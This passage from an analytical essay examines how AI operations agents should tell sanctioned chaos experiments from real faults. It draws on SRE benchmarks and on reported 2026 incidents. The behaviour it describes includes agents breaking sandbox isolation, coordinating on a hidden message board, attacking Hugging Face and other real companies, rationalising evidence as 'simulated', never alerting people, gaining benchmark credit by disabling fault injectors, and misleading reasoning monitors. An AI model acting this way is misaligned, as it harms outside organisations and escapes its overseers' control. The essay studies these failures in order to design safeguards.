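Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognize that it can't solve a problem. Tane assumes it will call for help, whereas Hochstein expects more failed repairs first. The STRATUS results make Hochstein's prediction plausible. STRATUS retried at least five times on more than 30% of the AIOpsLab repair problems, and without undo its retries rarely succeeded. A chaos experiment could cause the same repeated failures, because an agent that keeps trying to repair a healthy service will fail until the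 engineers remove the fault.

The shop can deal with part of this by limiting the agent's repair attempts. After two failed repairs, say, the agent undoes what it can, stops making changes and pages a person with a list of what it tried. Ordinary software, not the agent, should enforce the limit, because an agent that misjudges its own chances will probably also misjudge when to give up.

It also helps if the agent proposes most of its repairs as changes for a person to review, which is one of the outcomes Tane wants. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that works this way as first responder for the company's software-testing systems. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and its fixes are most often code changes that the engineer on call reviews. That delay is more acceptable when a test system is broken than when a shop can't take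 payments.

### One budget for experiments and repairs

Chaos experiments and automatic repairs both stress a system, and a company may approve each without considering the other. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Sayali Patil proposes counting both against a single "resilience budget", a running estimate of how much more disturbance the system can take before it breaks its service commitments.

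Patil would calculate the budget from four signals. The most important is how quickly the system is using up its permitted errors for the month. The others are whether the slowest requests are getting slower, how full shared resources such as database connections are, and whether customers are behaving differently, for example by abandoning purchases. Every experiment and agent action draws on the budget. If the budget falls below a set minimum, the agent waits or escalates.

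On Tuesday, the shop might start with 100 points and a floor of 40. The experiment uses 30, which leaves 70. If the agent wants to restart the payment service at a cost of 35, that would leave 35, so it has to wait or call someone. Stopping the experiment would return its 30 points and make room for the restart. (These numbers are invented, and Patil doesn't give a formula for turning the signals into points.)

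The budget catches collisions that neither team would notice alone, and it works even if the agent never finds out that the fault was deliberate. But a serious outage also uses up the budget, so a strict floor would forbid repairs when customers most need them. The shop would need an exception for actions that reduce stress on the system, such as stopping an experiment or turning away some requests, and someone available to approve the rest.

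### When approval requests come too fast

Limits like these send more decisions to people, who may not judge them well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's AI coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

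The testers weren't protecting real systems, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated checker, so engineers guarding their own payment service might do better. But the decline over a session is a bad sign for any policy that often asks for approval. Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have made the agent ask 1,904 times in 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack.

The shop should therefore have the agent ask for approval rarely and cover more in each request. Observing, annotating, asking the owner and stopping a harmful experiment need no approval. For other actions, the agent can present a whole repair plan instead of one command at a time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than danger. An automated checker can screen the plans first, but Anthropic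 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### When caution gives an attacker time

An agent that waits for a person also gives a real intruder more time to work. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another (their "breakout time"). The fastest took 27 seconds. Waiting five minutes for a system's owner to reply is reasonable when payments are slightly slow, but it could be far too long during an intrusion.

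Caution also has drawbacks in ordinary outages. When Cai and colleagues raised GuardedAct's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, harmful outcomes fell from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions passed to people rose from 5% to 80%. How long an agent should wait depends on how likely the fault is to be real and how quickly the damage grows.

The agent can respond to intruders quickly without doing anything permanent. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may cut off a live session or isolate an email by itself, but needs a person's authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. For every action it proposes, it has to write a reversal script that an analyst can run with one click. Before containing anything, it tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates the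 company's web addresses.

The shop's agent could likewise suspend the clerk's account within seconds and investigate afterward. If the intruder is real, the suspension slows the attack. It doesn't spoil a red-team exercise, and if the clerk was only working late, someone restores the account in a few minutes. The shop should still cap how many accounts the agent can suspend in an hour and exempt a few emergency accounts, because an intruder who knows what triggers a suspension could use it to lock the defenders out.

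## Can agents tell an injected fault from a real one by inspection?

If the shop's agent could tell from the system alone that engineers had caused Tuesday's delay, it would have much less need for records and signatures. The best evidence on this comes from benchmarks in which researchers break a test system and have an agent repair it. They show how well agents find causes, and how easily an agent can score points by switching off the tool that caused the fault. None requires the agent to decide whether a fault is deliberate.

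### How SREGym tests agents

*SREGym*, from May 2026, contains 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. For each problem, it deploys a working application, such as a hotel-booking site or a social network, sends it simulated traffic and breaks something. The faults range from a wrong port number to failing disk reads. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces, and run Kubernetes commands to inspect or change the system.

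The agent first submits a diagnosis in plain language. A language model grades it using nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and what it affects. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, these grades agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time. The agent then makes its repair, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. A run is an end-to-end success only if the diagnosis and the repair both pass.

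The researchers tested STRATUS, the system designed around undoing its own repairs, with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. They also tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each combination attempted every problem three times on a quiet system and three times with noise. The noise consisted of small, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a pod crashing and restarting or the network dropping a few packets. Every five minutes, the software ran two randomly chosen kinds of noise for two minutes each.

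Like a chaos experiment, noise is temporary, shows up in the telemetry, and isn't what the agent should be fixing.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet → noisy | Successful repair, quiet → noisy | End-to-end success, quiet → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
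| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Claude Code's end-to-end successes fell from 164 of 270 runs to 145. That drop could be partly luck, but diagnosis got worse in all four combinations. Repairs were less affected, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time when there was noise.

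### Stopping at the first plausible cause

The researchers read through what the agents had done and found that every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure it had to fix, even if that anomaly was noise. In one problem, the front end of a shop was missing a setting that it needed to send requests. STRATUS blamed a low memory limit on another service, Claude Code blamed the tool that collects traces, and neither looked at the front end. In another problem, the fault was a wrong database password. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still concluded that the problem was a shortage of memory.

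On Tuesday, an agent like this might find the slow payment calls, assume they are the incident and stop looking. It would then probably miss anything else that was failing at the same time.

In one run, the agent diagnosed an injected delay that didn't exist. The actual fault was a setting that made the services stop too often to clear out unused memory. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services in the traces and concluded that a network rule was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction. It never looked at the memory setting. If it had been told to ignore injected delays, it might have left this fault alone.

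An agent can also remove a fault without understanding it. On a quiet system, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired about 62% of the failures it misdiagnosed. The researchers saw agents do this by applying a standard remedy for a familiar symptom, or by trying something else when the problem persisted. An agent could end a chaos experiment the same way without learning that one was running.

### Newer models

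These models date from early 2026, and newer ones do far better. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, compare models on SREGym-Lite, a smaller set of 17 faults. Claude Sonnet 5's best end-to-end score was 45.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 76.5%. Their agent, Devin Oncall, diagnosed and repaired all 17 faults when it used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement looks even larger compared with the results in Arora and Bhavya (2025), *From Chaos to Confidence*, where AI models resolved only 13.8% of IBM's 50 or so failure scenarios, although that was a different test.

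It isn't clear whether the SREGym-Lite runs included noise, and a perfect score there doesn't mean agents have stopped jumping to conclusions. Rachleff and colleagues write that in production, agents still stop at the first plausible root cause, and an engineer has to tell them to dig deeper. Their remedy is a second agent that reviews the first agent's reasoning during the investigation and objects if, for example, the first agent blames a recent deployment only because of its timing.

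*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on harder repair tasks, 20 in all, and the best combination passed 64.3% of the time. To pass, an agent must stay within the permitted scope and make a repair that keeps working under new traffic and after a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault.

Some faults hardly need an agent. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which ordinary code collects the evidence and a model called Jev picks answers from a list. The pipeline passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on an older, 21-fault version of SREGym-Lite, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. Jev can choose only from the options it gets, so it could identify a fault as injected only if the company using the pipeline put "planned experiment" on the list.

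I expect finding what is broken to become routine fairly soon, at least for common faults. These scores are little evidence of whether an agent can tell that someone caused a fault on purpose.

### Switching off the injector for credit

SREGym was partly a response to two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which also break applications on live Kubernetes systems. According to Fu and colleagues, a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears. Neither benchmark checks how the agent achieved this.

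*SREGym* reports that the injector in both benchmarks runs as an identifiable pod, so an agent can get credit for a repair by disabling it. This flaw in the set-up isn't evidence of how often agents would do so.

Six of ITBench's 36 scenarios for operations agents use Chaos Mesh to inject the fault, so the application has no defect to repair and the only solution is to remove the injected fault. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, restarting pods is enough, so the agent can pass without finding the fault.

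SREGym mostly injects defects instead. For example, it changes a port number to a wrong one, and the agent has to find the error and restore the right number. A proxy hides the fault-injection software from the agent. The final checks measure the state of the live system, such as the share of user requests that succeed, rather than alerts, so clearing an alert isn't enough to pass.

This makes SREGym a fairer test of diagnosis, but less like a company that runs chaos experiments. At the shop, the chaos tool is visible, and an agent with read access may well come across its experiments. A benchmark with a hidden injector can't show what the agent would do after finding them. Disabling the injector is cheating in a benchmark, but at the shop the same command could be the right response to an experiment that is hurting customers, or it could ruin an experiment that is going well.

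### Points for removing every fault

Researchers created every fault in these benchmarks on purpose, in systems they control, so the faults are in a sense authorized, but the agent's job is still to remove them.

The clearest example is SRE-Marathon, where Tian and colleagues list 273 of their 700 faults as chaos tests. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for locating the cause and a third for repairing it. An agent that recognized a chaos test and deliberately left it alone would get two-thirds at most. The injected faults also end after 4 to 12 minutes, and only repairs completed before then count, so the agent earns points by cutting short a fault that was about to end. (Few agents managed this. The best overall score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time.)

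Fu and colleagues accept a task only if an agent that does nothing fails it. This is sensible quality control for a repair benchmark, but it would rule out a task built around a sanctioned fault, where the agent should leave the fault alone.

ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench that scores only diagnosis, may discourage agents from mentioning a chaos tool. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs it, penalizes models for naming contributing causes beyond the true one, so a model that diagnosed the fault correctly but also named the tool as a cause could lose marks. At the shop, though, a running chaos tool might be the most useful thing the agent could report.

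Testing an agent doesn't change it, so today's agents haven't necessarily learned to undo experiments. An agent that repairs everything when told to may also leave a fault alone when told to. Training is the bigger worry. *SREGym* also presents itself as a "live training ground" for agents. It counts 3,623 workable pairs of a fault and a component, each of which could serve as an exercise in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its results. Tian and colleagues suggest using their metrics in the same way.

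*Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Datadog trained a model specifically to investigate production problems. It isn't clear whether Datadog used injected faults in the training. A model trained only on benchmarks like these would get a lot of practice removing deliberate faults but none leaving them alone. Its developers could probably correct this by adding cases that reward the model for leaving a fault alone.

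### Tests that reward restraint

A limited search, which did not cover tests of security agents, found no published test that scores an agent on leaving a sanctioned fault alone. The closest match was Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, which includes control tasks with no injected failure to check whether the agent concludes that there is no incident. Fu and colleagues count 195 of these among its 1,079 tasks. They compare 13 benchmarks, including their own, and fully credit only *ORCA-Bench* with including cases where changing nothing is correct. They give AIOpsLab partial credit.

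A control task with a healthy system is much easier than a sanctioned fault, though, because the agent only has to notice that nothing is wrong. During Tuesday's sanctioned fault, payments really are slow, and the agent has to leave them slow. ORCA-bench also tests only diagnosis, so an agent can't fail by making an unwanted repair.

SREGym's noise also comes close to testing this. A diagnosis loses marks if it blames a component unrelated to the failure, so the agent has some reason to ignore noise. But the repair check covers the main fault and the health of the system, so an agent that also "fixed" some noise could still pass.

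### Why inspection has a limit

Agents will probably get better at spotting injected faults, because many injections leave clues. The shop's delay starts at exactly 14:00, adds a round 300 milliseconds and affects a steady 5% of calls. The chaos tool may also have left a rule on the machine or an object on the cluster. An agent that finds all these clues has good reason to suspect an experiment.

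Engineers want injected faults to resemble real ones because they learn more from realistic experiments. A perfectly faithful injection would put the software in the same state as the real fault and produce the same logs and metrics, so even a very capable agent couldn't use those measurements to tell which kind of fault it was seeing. Some injections are already this faithful. For example, a wrong port number that an engineer sets as an exercise is a real misconfiguration, and it differs from an accidental one only in how it got there.

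Even an agent that could detect every injected fault couldn't tell by inspection whether the fault was permitted, because permission is not a physical property of a fault. Suppose the payment team withdraws its permission at 14:07 but the chaos tool keeps running. At 14:08 the affected calls are still 300 milliseconds slow, just as they were at 14:06, but the delay is no longer permitted. Similarly, a hired tester and a thief who log in with the same stolen password can leave identical log entries. An intruder who takes over the chaos tool can also produce faults that look like those from a genuine experiment.

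In one case from Su and colleagues, a server kept running out of memory because each new copy received 16 megabytes instead of the 256 in its template. The pipeline correctly traced this to a rule that rewrote the limit whenever a copy started, and all five attempts passed. An engineer could act on that diagnosis, but it too leaves open whether the rule was a mistake, an experiment or sabotage. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes an ITBench-AA incident with seven alerts about high error rates, where the correct diagnosis was human error because servers had gone offline for maintenance. The error rates would have looked the same if somebody had approved the maintenance and planned for the errors, though the maintenance would hardly have been a mistake then.

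The agent can also inspect an experiment record or a signed token, but then it is relying on what somebody with authority has said about the fault, which inspecting the system was supposed to make unnecessary. Being able to recognize a simulation wouldn't help the agent either, because the shop runs its experiments on the live system with real customers.

Inspection is still worth doing, but the agent shouldn't stop responding to a fault based on what it finds there alone. If it finds a chaos tool delaying payment calls, it can look for the right record, ask the right person, and end the delay if customers start to suffer.

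### A paired test for standing down

A test of standing down could use the same fault several times and change only the authorization. For Tuesday's delay, it might look like this:

| Version | What the agent can find | What it has to do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned | A valid token that covers the delay | Leave the delay alone, keep watching it, and return to normal duty when it ends |
| Real | No claim that anyone planned the delay | Repair it or call for help within five minutes |
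| Forged | A token signed with the wrong key, or a log entry that calls the delay a drill | Repair it or call for help within five minutes, and report the false claim |

The same tool should produce the delay in all three versions, and it should be visible to the agent either every time or never. Otherwise the agent could learn to stand down whenever it sees a chaos tool, and ignore the token. The researchers have to cause every fault themselves, so "real" here means real within the simulated shop.

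The agent should get credit for a fault only if it handles all three versions correctly. An agent that repairs everything would be right in two-thirds of cases, and one that ignores everything would be right in a third, but both would score zero. So would an agent that crashed or ran out of time, which would otherwise pass the sanctioned version because it left the fault alone. The results should also report repairs of sanctioned faults separately from failures to repair real ones, because a company may be willing to lose a few experiments but not to ignore an outage.

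A test with only valid and forged tokens would be too easy, since a few lines of code can check a signature. Harder versions could include a valid token for a different service, a delay that grows beyond the permitted size, permission that the owner withdraws halfway through, or a second, unplanned fault in the same service. These would test whether the agent can match a fault to its authorization and notice when the authorization no longer covers it.

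Researchers could build on existing benchmarks. SREGym already has the faults and a way to hide the injector. SRE-Marathon records every action an agent takes, so a program could check afterwards whether the agent touched the payment service or the chaos tool during a sanctioned delay. Incident-Arena checks whether an agent went beyond its permitted scope. Researchers would mainly need to add the authorization and a scoring rule under which a run can succeed even if the fault is still there at the end of its planned twenty minutes. Thirty faults in three versions, with three runs of each, would take 270 runs, the same number that each agent and model completed on SREGym without noise.

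## What happens when a real event is taken for an exercise

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests made the break-ins harder to recognize. At OpenAI, the people who answered the first alarm traced it to the test and let the test continue. At Anthropic, the models treated real companies as part of the exercise.

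These AI agents were attacking systems rather than operating them, so the cases can't show how often an operations agent would ignore a real fault. But they show in detail how an agent that believes somebody has approved a test can explain away evidence to the contrary. The shop's agent would hold a similar belief whenever it stood down.

### OpenAI's decisions from June 27 to July 20

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, without the safeguards in its public products. The agents could install software from an internal package store, but they weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other.

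According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On June 26, some of them gained administrator access to the package store. OpenAI's staff then made a series of decisions:

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert showed port sweeps (programs trying many network connections to see which ones answer). Responders traced them to an ExploitGym evaluation. | The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't required. |
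| July 5 | The package store had failed under heavy agent activity late on July 4. Responders found an unauthorized account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. | They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the routes the agents had used. |
| July 7 | A rebuilt store was running. | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. |
| July 17 | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had announced a break-in the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data. |
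| July 19 | An alert showed unusual account activity around the package store. Responders traced it to ExploitGym. | They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies' evidence matched. |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own commands on 41 worker programs on its production servers and copied four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

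The responders on June 27 were right that the port sweeps came from an OpenAI evaluation. A hacking test will produce some port sweeps, so the alert alone was weak evidence of trouble. But the responders had also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The agents were supposed to be isolated and had no permission to do either. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue.

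Knowing who caused the activity wasn't enough to tell whether it was allowed. OpenAI could let its agents attack test machines, but it couldn't authorize an attack on Hugging Face, because only a system's owner can approve a fault in it. Even inside OpenAI, permission to attack a test machine didn't cover the package store.

The decision to restart was more cautious, because the staff had found and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. But they hadn't dealt with the agents' behavior. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had seen it on June 27. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8 and set up a new message board that afternoon.

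Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents used a different flaw in July. But it would have given OpenAI two more weeks to investigate, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

When Hugging Face, whose site OpenAI's agents had used, announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it on July 17 as a possible victim. OpenAI already knew that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken over an internal server less than two weeks earlier. Contacting Hugging Face was sensible, but somebody could also have checked whether the test had reached it.

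### What the agents knew

The agents understood the limits better than the on-call staff seem to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two people from METR, an AI evaluation organization, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found during six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

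Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reviewers found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

So the agents' supervisors had treated unauthorized activity as an acceptable part of a test, but the agents' reasoning contained evidence that it wasn't. The agents themselves hadn't mistaken a real company for a simulated one. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on its internal coding agents rather than on research tests like this one.

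METR's search found no case in which an agent tried to alert a person, and only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board with other agents that were taking part in the same attack.

An operations agent has a different job, and reporting problems is a large part of it. Even so, the organization should give its agent a direct way to reach a person who isn't involved in the exercise. It also shouldn't let several agents treat each other's inaction as evidence that no action is needed, because if one agent stands down and four others follow its example, those four add no independent judgment.

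METR's reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation, so it can't explain the advice on June 27.

### Three models that met real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

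The models were playing capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, which an outside company ran, was misconfigured and did have internet access. Neither company knew this, and the instructions did not limit where the models could look.

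The three models responded differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Signs that the target was real | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model eventually recognized in every run that the company's system was real. | It continued the attack every time. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. |
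| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It noticed that the public site where it wanted to publish a software package looked like the real internet. | It decided that the site was simulated and published a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it. |
| An internal research model (one run) | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later it recognized a real company. | It stopped attacking that company. |

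Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early on, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." But it didn't recognize the organizations that vouched for the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the computers' 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. It concluded from these two clues that it was still in a simulation.

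After that, the model interpreted new evidence to fit the same conclusion. When security companies' automated scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. It had needed an email address to publish the package, so it had looked for a phone number to register one and even tried to find money to pay for the number, which a capture-the-flag exercise would hardly require.

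Anthropic initially regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how closely their behavior matches what their developers intend. Since a longer investigation in September, it has attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and says it shouldn't have relied so much on what the models said they believed. It also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

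An AI agent can cause this kind of harm without having a false belief about its environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

### How the belief absorbed the evidence

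Anthropic's September assessment includes experiments on why the models continued. In one, the researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the run. These copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labeled new evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real the rest of the time.

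The model could therefore recognize the signs, but it interpreted them differently after hundreds of steps spent on the exercise. (Test environments often imitate real ones closely, so the separate copies would presumably call some simulated results real too. The gap between 79% and 1% is more informative than either number alone.)

The researchers also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though the evidence had become stronger in the meantime.

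Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed the model's statements more than its actions. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers edited the record to make the internet look more clearly real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before.

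The model responded much better when the researchers added a line stating plainly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated site where it could upload the package instead.

Reminders worked for only a short time. The researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 55% with one step in between and 40% with three. An instruction at the start of a shift may therefore have little effect on an agent that has been standing down for an hour, though nobody seems to have tested this on operations agents.

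Questioning the model about its doubts didn't help much either. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when the researchers challenged it.

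The internal research model looks better in the original account than in the experiments. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 did not do. But when the researchers reran the model from the moment it recognized the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had about a 43% chance of backing off within a hundred actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

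The researchers reran this model from the point where its original target went offline, this time telling it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It abandoned the task every time, within four steps. Part of the problem may therefore have been that it had no acceptable way to stop.

An operations agent usually has an incentive to stand down, because that is easier than investigating further. The operations team could make it just as easy to reopen the question of whether an event is real. For example, the agent should be able to ask for a second opinion without first proving that its earlier judgment was wrong.

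Newer models seem less prone to this, but they still do it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

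### Reviewers can adopt the same mistake

An operations team might have a second AI model check the agent's decisions to stand down. This helps less if the second model reads the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that block actions while a test is running reliably caught the behavior.

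METR's reviewers had a similar problem. Their AI assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One assistant described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second assistant suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

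People also dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic found that some of its human reviewers had rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long.

A reviewer should therefore see the raw evidence and the written limits of the exercise before it sees anyone's explanation. Without the limits, it would flag every port sweep in a legitimate hacking test, and people would soon start to ignore it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the model has access, but the claim can be false, as it was here, and a model that trusts it may then misread everything it finds.

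### Two false alarms in the other direction

People have also mistaken exercises for real events. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other US command centers showed a large Soviet missile attack. The US General Accounting Office, which audited the warning system for Congress, found that test data had entered the live warning computers by mistake. Fighter aircraft took off, but within about six minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

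On January 13, 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, the recorded message included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also "this is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real and sent an alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

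The NORAD officers could correct their mistake quickly because the satellites and radars didn't depend on the computers that held the test data. In Hawaii, the staff learned within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had no plan for withdrawing an alert.

A bias towards treating every event as real would also cause harm. When tests were mistaken for real events, aircraft were launched in one case and people across a state were terrified in the other. It's better to make it easy to reconsider the judgment that an event is only a test.

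### What should reopen the judgment

An agent that asks whether an event is real or a test can always explain realistic evidence as part of a realistic test. As Anthropic wrote in July, a realistic-looking target isn't clear evidence that a model has left a simulation. The question is even less useful at the shop because it runs its experiments on the live system.

"Is this still within the permission?" is a better question, because a realistic appearance doesn't answer it either way. The agent can compare each event with written limits. The cases suggest six kinds of evidence that should make it ask again:

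| Evidence | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The activity reaches a system or organization that the permission doesn't cover. | OpenAI's agents took over the package store and later broke into Hugging Face. |
| The activity gains a power that the exercise doesn't need. | The agents created administrator accounts for themselves. |
| The activity returns after a fix that should have stopped it. | The agents regained internet access within hours of the restart. |
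| Somebody outside the exercise reports a matching problem. | Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16. |
| The "test" explanation needs a new assumption to survive. | Anthropic's research model decided that somebody had built a replica of the whole internet. |
| A source that the exercise can't affect contradicts the explanation. | NORAD's satellites and radars showed no missiles. |

The fifth kind is the hardest for an agent to notice, because each new assumption can seem reasonable when it comes up. Mythos 5 could explain the certificates, the date and the scanners one at a time. The shop can make this easier to detect by having the agent write a note, when it first stands down, of what the exercise should and shouldn't produce. The agent can't edit the note afterwards. If it later needs to add something to explain what it sees, ordinary software reopens the question of whether the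 event is an exercise.

These signs can appear without an attack, because testers make mistakes and two companies can have unrelated problems in the same week. But when they do appear, someone has to check the activity again rather than rely on the earlier judgment that it was an exercise.

That check needs a deadline and a default action, or it could drag on while the damage grows. Under OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alerts, the paged staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

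This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On June 27, responders would have had to show that the message board and the route into the network were harmless, and tracing them to an evaluation wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That's plausible, but the company received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so the rule for what to do after an alert may matter more than getting one earlier.

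A thirty-minute check would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the intruding agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers. Many criminals move faster, so an operations agent that suspects an intrusion should still suspend the account first and then use the half hour to check.

The rule will sometimes interrupt a legitimate test. But if a company has to pause every test, its limits probably don't match what its tests do, and it should correct the limits in advance instead of telling its responders to ignore the alerts.

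### A penetration test at the shop

Suppose the shop uses an AI agent to look for security flaws. It has signed permission to attack a practice copy of the checkout from 9:00 to 17:00 on Wednesday, and the operations agent can verify that permission. According to the operations agent's note, it should expect port sweeps and failed logins on the practice copy, and no activity anywhere else.

At 10:12, the operations agent detects a port sweep. The sweep comes from the testing agent's machine and reaches only the practice copy, so the operations agent stands down.

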